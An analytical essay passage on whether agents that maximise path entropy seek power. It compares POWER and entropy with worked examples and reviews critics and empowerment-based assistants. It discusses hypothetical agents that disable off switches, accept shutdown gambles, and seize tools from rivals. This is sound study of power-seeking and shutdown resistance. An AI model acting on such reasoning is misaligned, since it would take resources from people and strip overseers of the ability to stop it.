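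The theorems also don't apply directly to a maximum occupancy agent, because its reward for reaching a state depends on its own policy rather than being fixed. The follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), drops the assumption that agents are optimal and covers many decision procedures that someone can redirect from one outcome to another by changing a setting. An agent built only to maximise path entropy has no setting that specifies an outcome. Its preference for open options follows directly from its objective, so explaining it doesn't require an argument about what most objectives have in common.

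### Objections to the argument from instrumental power

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also considers agents with randomly chosen desires. He finds that instrumental rationality biases them towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping their current desires. A maximum occupancy agent with positive β has the opposite of the first bias, because it is rewarded for uncertainty.

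Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, reports that Gallow also finds a tendency to preserve options, but doubts that it would lead an agent to disempower people. Removing people could close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. An agent that tends to preserve its options also need not tend to make them as secure as possible.

Thorstad also objects that a proof that power is useful doesn't show that an agent would seek it by any means. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He adds that an agent acts on the values it has, not on the rearranged versions of them that the theorems count. Turner and colleagues accept part of this, since they note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

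In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partly answers both critics. He proves that power, under several definitions, is useful for most final goals, without assuming that agents collect rewards over time. But he also proves that no such definition can rank every set of options, so someone who doesn't know an agent's goals often can't predict what it will do. He expects such predictions to be more useful for agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

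These objections are much weaker against an agent that maximises only path entropy. Its designer chose the objective, so its values are known, and path entropy ranks every option by assigning it a number. The agent also has no concern for fairness or welfare to hold it back. Gallow's point about other people still applies, because they may help the agent more, as a source of varied futures, than they hinder it, depending on whether its path entropy includes them.

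### Does path entropy track power?

In the LessWrong discussion *[LINK] Causal Entropic Forces*, one commenter thought that "power" would be a better word than "entropy" for what Wissner-Gross and Freer describe. An example with four states shows the difference. As before, each state has an independent random reward between 0 and 1. An agent that can choose its state takes the best one and has an expected reward of 0.8, while an agent that moves at random has an expected reward of 0.5.

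If the first agent chooses its actions with equal probability, the state entropy is ln 4 = 1.386 nats in both cases, so path entropy calculated from states alone can't distinguish control from noise. The table also lists the reward a maximum occupancy agent with α = 1 would receive at each step.

| Situation | POWER | State entropy | Occupancy reward, β = 0 | Occupancy reward, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
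| Four actions, each leading to its own state | 0.8 | 1.386 | 1.386 | 1.386 |
| Four actions, all leading to a random state | 0.5 | 1.386 | 1.386 | 2.773 |
| One action, leading to a random state | 0.5 | 1.386 | 0 | 1.386 |

Setting β to zero removes the reward for noise, but the agent still can't tell four working buttons from four disconnected ones. With β = 1, it prefers the disconnected ones.

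The measures agree better in a deterministic world where every action has a different result, because more options then mean both more power and more entropy. They still grow at different rates. With n states to choose from, POWER is n/(n + 1) and the entropy is ln n. Going from 10 states to 100 raises POWER from 0.909 to 0.990, so there is little left to gain. Path entropy rises by 2.303 nats per step, and by the same amount again from 100 states to 1,000.

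Whether an agent maximises POWER or path entropy affects how much it would risk for more options. Suppose it can either keep ten states to choose from or toss a fair coin that leads to 10,000 states or to shutdown. The average POWER is 0.909 for the safe choice and 0.75 for the gamble. The average path entropy is 2.303 nats per step for the safe choice and 4.605 for the gamble. An agent that maximises path entropy would therefore gamble, although agents with random reward functions would do worse on average if they did.

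### How much would it take?

The agents that Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe seek energy only to prolong their future, so they have less reason to seek more as their store grows. Suppose an agent has two choices per step, each step uses one unit of energy, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Increasing its store from 10 units to 20 raises its discounted path entropy by 1.57 nats. Increasing it from 40 to 80 adds only 0.10 nats, because the extra steps are so far in the future that they are heavily discounted.

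Tools, money and machines can give the agent more actions to choose from at each step, and discounting sets no similar limit on this gain. Each doubling of the number of actions adds 0.693 nats per step, or 6.93 nats in total. Even an agent with plenty of energy could therefore have a strong reason to acquire equipment.

Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents, but they say nobody yet formally understands when pursuing POWER disempowers others. Thorstad considers this the missing step in the argument, since avoiding shutdown doesn't by itself require taking everyone else's resources.

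Thorstad also describes a way to satisfy an agent's preference for options without giving it any influence. He replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. By Turner and colleagues' argument, most reward functions would favour going there. Their defenders could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all these states are much the same, but then they could no longer infer from counting states alone that it would avoid shutdown.

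A path-entropy agent has no grounds for rejecting Dreamland as monotonous, because it values variety in paths regardless of what they contain. With 100 connected states and γ = 0.9, Dreamland is worth 46.05 nats once the agent is inside, compared with 6.93 for a life with two choices per step. But Dreamland has to run on a computer that someone could switch off, so the agent has the usual reason to disable the switch. To prevent this, a designer would have to make Dreamland secure or leave the agent no means of securing it.

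### A pet behind a fence

In one experiment, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues included a pet's movements in the agent's objective. The agent and its pet shared a five-by-five grid, where a fence in the middle column could block the pet but not the agent. The agent could open or close the fence using a lever in the bottom left corner. The pet started in the bottom right corner and moved at random. Neither needed food or could die.

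With β = 0, the fence was open about half the time, and the pet spent most of its time on the side where it started. The agent used the lever because it provided an extra action in that corner, not because of its effect on the pet. As β rose, the agent left the fence open for longer, and at β = 1 the fence was open almost all the time. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe this as a basic form of altruism, because the agent gives up some of its own action entropy so that the pet can move more freely.

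A pet beside the fence and away from the other walls has nine possible moves when the fence is open and six when it is closed, so the incentive is ln 9 − ln 6 = 0.405 nats per step.

In a variant that the researchers didn't test, a loose pet would take away one of the agent's nine moves at every step, a loss of ln 9 − ln 8 = 0.118 nats per step. With β = 0, the agent would then have a reason to shut the pet in. If the pet gained 0.405 nats per step from an open fence, the agent would free it whenever the designer set β above about 0.29.

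It is too generous to call the β = 1 agent altruistic, however, because it values the randomness of the pet's movements and would open the fence just as readily for a leaf blowing in the wind. If the pet always walked straight to its bowl, the agent could predict every step. The pet's state-transition entropy would then be zero whether the fence was open or closed, so the agent would have no reason to let it out. The same problem would arise with people, who are often predictable when they know what they want.

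### Rivals for the same futures

Two agents may want the same resources even if neither is hostile to the other. Suppose an agent without tools can only wait, and the two agents find ten tools that each give their owner one more action. An agent with all ten has ln 11 = 2.398 nats per step, and one with five has ln 6 = 1.792. An agent that counts only its own choices would take all ten if it could.

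An agent that counted both agents' choices would divide the tools equally. Giving each agent five tools yields a total entropy of 3.584 nats, while giving all ten to one agent yields 2.398. Because entropy is logarithmic, an extra tool adds more of it for an agent that has few.

Wissner-Gross's point about cooperation also partly holds in this example. If the two agents could find 30 tools by working together and then shared them equally, each would have ln 16 = 2.773 nats per step. That is more than either could get by seizing the original ten, so even a selfish agent would help with the search. After the search, though, the agent would do better still by keeping all 30 tools, which would give it 3.434 nats. It would share only if it still needed its partner or couldn't overpower it.

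### Maximising other people's options

Some researchers have tried building agents that increase people's options instead of their own. Turner and colleagues cite experiments in which game characters became adversaries when they minimised a human player's empowerment and helpful companions when they maximised it.

Yuqing Du and colleagues applied empowerment to assistance in 2020. A helper normally has to infer what a person wants, and it can do harm if it guesses wrong. Their assistant instead tries to increase the person's control over the surroundings, which should be useful for many possible goals. They tested a simplified measure of empowerment with people piloting a simulated craft. In 2024, Vivek Myers and colleagues developed a way to estimate a person's influence in more complicated settings and applied it to the cooperative cooking game Overcooked.

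Empowerment solves the problem of the predictable pet because it depends on what the pet could do, not what it usually does. An open fence gives the pet more places to go, even if the pet always walks to its bowl.

But people don't always need more options. Someone who has decided to see a play wants help getting to the theatre, and an assistant that only maximised their options might prefer that they keep the ticket unused. An assistant that serves one person may also do so at others' expense. In the tools example, it would give that person all ten.

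In 2025, Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham addressed the second problem with an objective that combines many people's long-term power to pursue a wide variety of goals. The objective gives extra weight to people with little power and accounts for risk and for how people are likely to behave. The agent maximises it only "softly", favouring better actions without always choosing the best one. Heitzig and Potham cautiously suggest that this might be safer than giving an AI system a fixed goal of its own.

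The proposal still relies on a model of what people can do and on a choice of which goals count. An assistant may also need resources to help people, and it can't help once someone has switched it off. An agent that maximised human options could therefore seek some power for itself, unless the options it counted included people's ability to stop it.
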